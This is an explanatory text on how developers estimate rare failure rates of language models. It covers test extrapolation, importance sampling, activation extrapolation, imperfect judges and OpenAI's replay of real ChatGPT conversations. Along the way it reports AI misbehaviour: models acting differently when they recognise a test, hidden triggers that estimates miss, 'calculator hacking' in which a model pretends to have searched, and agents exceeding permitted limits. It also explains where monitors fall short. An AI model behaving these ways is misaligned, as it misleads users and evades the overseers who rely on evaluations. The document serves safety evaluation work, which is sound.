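The forecast assumes that the riskiest deployment queries will continue the line set by the riskiest test queries. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries would miss this format 90% of the time, and when it did, the line would describe only the other queries. But a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten in this format. For this reason, failures would be hard to forecast in Dubiński and colleagues' models, which misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their harmful training data.

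In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast can also fail on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and estimated the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a result about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues had found that the same method more often forecast too high, but these results show that developers can't assume it will overestimate the risk.

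A better curve may not solve this. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the tail's shape on a toxicity benchmark. Both kinds of scoring failed preliminary checks. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict a model's behaviour on rare inputs if its behaviour on common inputs carries little information about rare ones.

The mix of queries can also change after the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. If risky queries became a hundred times more common, a model improved to fail on them a hundred times less often would still produce such failures at the same overall rate.

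### Searching for the failure or modelling the activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem whose true answer they could measure. They fed random strings of tokens to small language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true rates by running 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

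Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q, in which the failure is common, and corrects for the change:

estimated rate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x), over inputs x drawn from q

Here p(x) is the input's original probability, and f(x) is 1 if the input causes the failure and 0 if not. Suppose a model fails whenever the input includes a word that appears in one input in a million, and half the inputs drawn from q include that word. In 1,000 samples from q, about 500 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, so the average over all 1,000 samples is about one in a million. Wu and Hilton found suitable distributions by calculating which changes to the input would raise the target token's score.

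Activation extrapolation can estimate the failure rate without finding an input that fails. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token. The better of the two versions tested splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine any first part with any second, which turns 65,000 samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

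Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But many raw estimates were exactly zero, and the error measure did not work on zeros, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's results using the known true rates, which a developer would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate them.

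Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event could be six successive one-in-ten events. It was the most accurate method on two of the three models when Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low estimates about equally. The older activation method did better when they penalised low estimates much more heavily, because its estimates were usually too high. A developer checking for a catastrophe might prefer that bias.

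In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to full responses. They push the model's activations towards unsafe behaviour, sample from this altered model, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but to 74% of them at least once when it answered each one 10,000 times. The researchers checked their estimates against those 10,000 attempts, so the experiment can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

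### Training against an estimate

Wu and Hilton argue that an estimated failure probability could itself be a training target. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, gradient descent can lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that fail and training on them, as Redwood did with its story filter. If the search finds no such inputs, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on. Activation extrapolation can produce an estimate above zero even when no failures have been found, so training on it could in principle reduce those undiscovered failures.

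A hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length code, illustrates the advantage of estimating a failure's probability over searching for an input that causes it. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because the codes behave as if they were random. An input that makes an AI model behave dangerously could be equally hard to find.

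When a developer trains a model on failures already found, each case is a real failure with a correct answer. But as the experiments on conditional misalignment showed, this training may fix the model's behavior only on the kinds of prompt it includes. Training the model to lower its estimated probability of failure could in theory affect every input in the distribution, provided that the activations on ordinary inputs contain some sign of the failure. If a hidden trigger changes the activations in a way that ordinary inputs never do, the estimate will miss it.

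Training could also lower the estimate without lowering the true rate, by making the estimate's assumptions less accurate. For example, the two parts of the activation might become dependent in a way that produces failures the method no longer counts. To check for this, a developer would need a second estimation method that isn't used in training. Wu and Hilton did not run such training, and their methods handle only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens are chosen independently.

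In related work, Schwarzer and Niekum told a language model never to reveal a password, scored how likely it was to reveal it on each prompt, and trained it so that the high scores in a large set of prompts followed the line fitted to a small set. They allowed only changes that would lower a prompt's risk. The squared forecast error on new prompts fell by a factor of about 60, and worst-case risk fell about as much as when they trained the model to minimise risk directly. Because the scores were continuous, training did not require the model to reveal the password, but the large set had to include the rare, risky kinds of prompt.

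### A judge that is wrong more often than the model

All these methods need a way to recognise a failure. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A developer samples ten million responses before training, when the failure rate is one in a million, and ten million afterwards, when it is one in a hundred million:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful responses | 10 | 0.1 |
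| Harmful responses flagged | 9 | 0.09 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Measured failure rate | 0.10009% | 0.10000% |

The training removes 99% of the failures, but the number of flagged responses falls by only nine. Chance alone typically changes the number of false alarms by about 100.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

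true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, here 0.9, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes, here 0.999. With exactly these values, the formula recovers the original rate of one in a million. But if the developer believes the specificity is 0.9991, the estimate is more than 100 times too high, and at 0.9989 it is negative. Measuring specificity on 10,000 labelled responses leaves a typical error of 0.0003, three times the size of either mistake. Negative estimates also occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates were negative on a dataset with too few labels.

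People could instead review all 10,009 flagged responses from before the training to separate the nine real failures from the false alarms. If they also reviewed the flagged responses from after the training, they would probably find no real failures, which would put the new rate below about one in three million. That would show an improvement, but it wouldn't establish a rate as low as one in a hundred million.

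Review doesn't help with failures the judge never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for customer transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. When such a judge reports a rate of zero, no correction can recover the true rate, and only independent checks by people can bound it. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permitted limits, bases its lower bound on violations that a program can verify and adds the judge's findings separately. A program can verify an action such as contacting a forbidden server, but not whether a sentence is misleading.

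### Replaying real conversations

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and test questions may differ from what users ask. OpenAI tried to reduce both problems by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply from each and had a new model write another. A second model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

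Across 60 comparisons, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Hard cases that are good for training can therefore be a poor guide to how often a failure will occur.

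The results were weaker for the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It seemed to do better than the tests built from difficult prompts, but the researchers had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmed. They had also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the data used to check them.

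The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. According to a later analysis, replay would still have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

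Replayed conversations also looked much less like tests than traditional evaluations did. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. They also include coding templates and other possible triggers in their natural proportions, so evaluators don't have to guess which ones matter.

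Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the results of these actions, using the original session and a copy of the code. A model that tried to tell real sessions from imitations did no better than chance. People outside OpenAI can replay WildChat conversations instead of OpenAI's traffic, but those date from 2023 and 2024. The average prediction from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic.

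The misbehaviour in this study mostly occurred between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the selection, as importance sampling does. This method could still miss a failure that depends on a new ability, such as using a tool that earlier models didn't have, because no past conversation would have required it.
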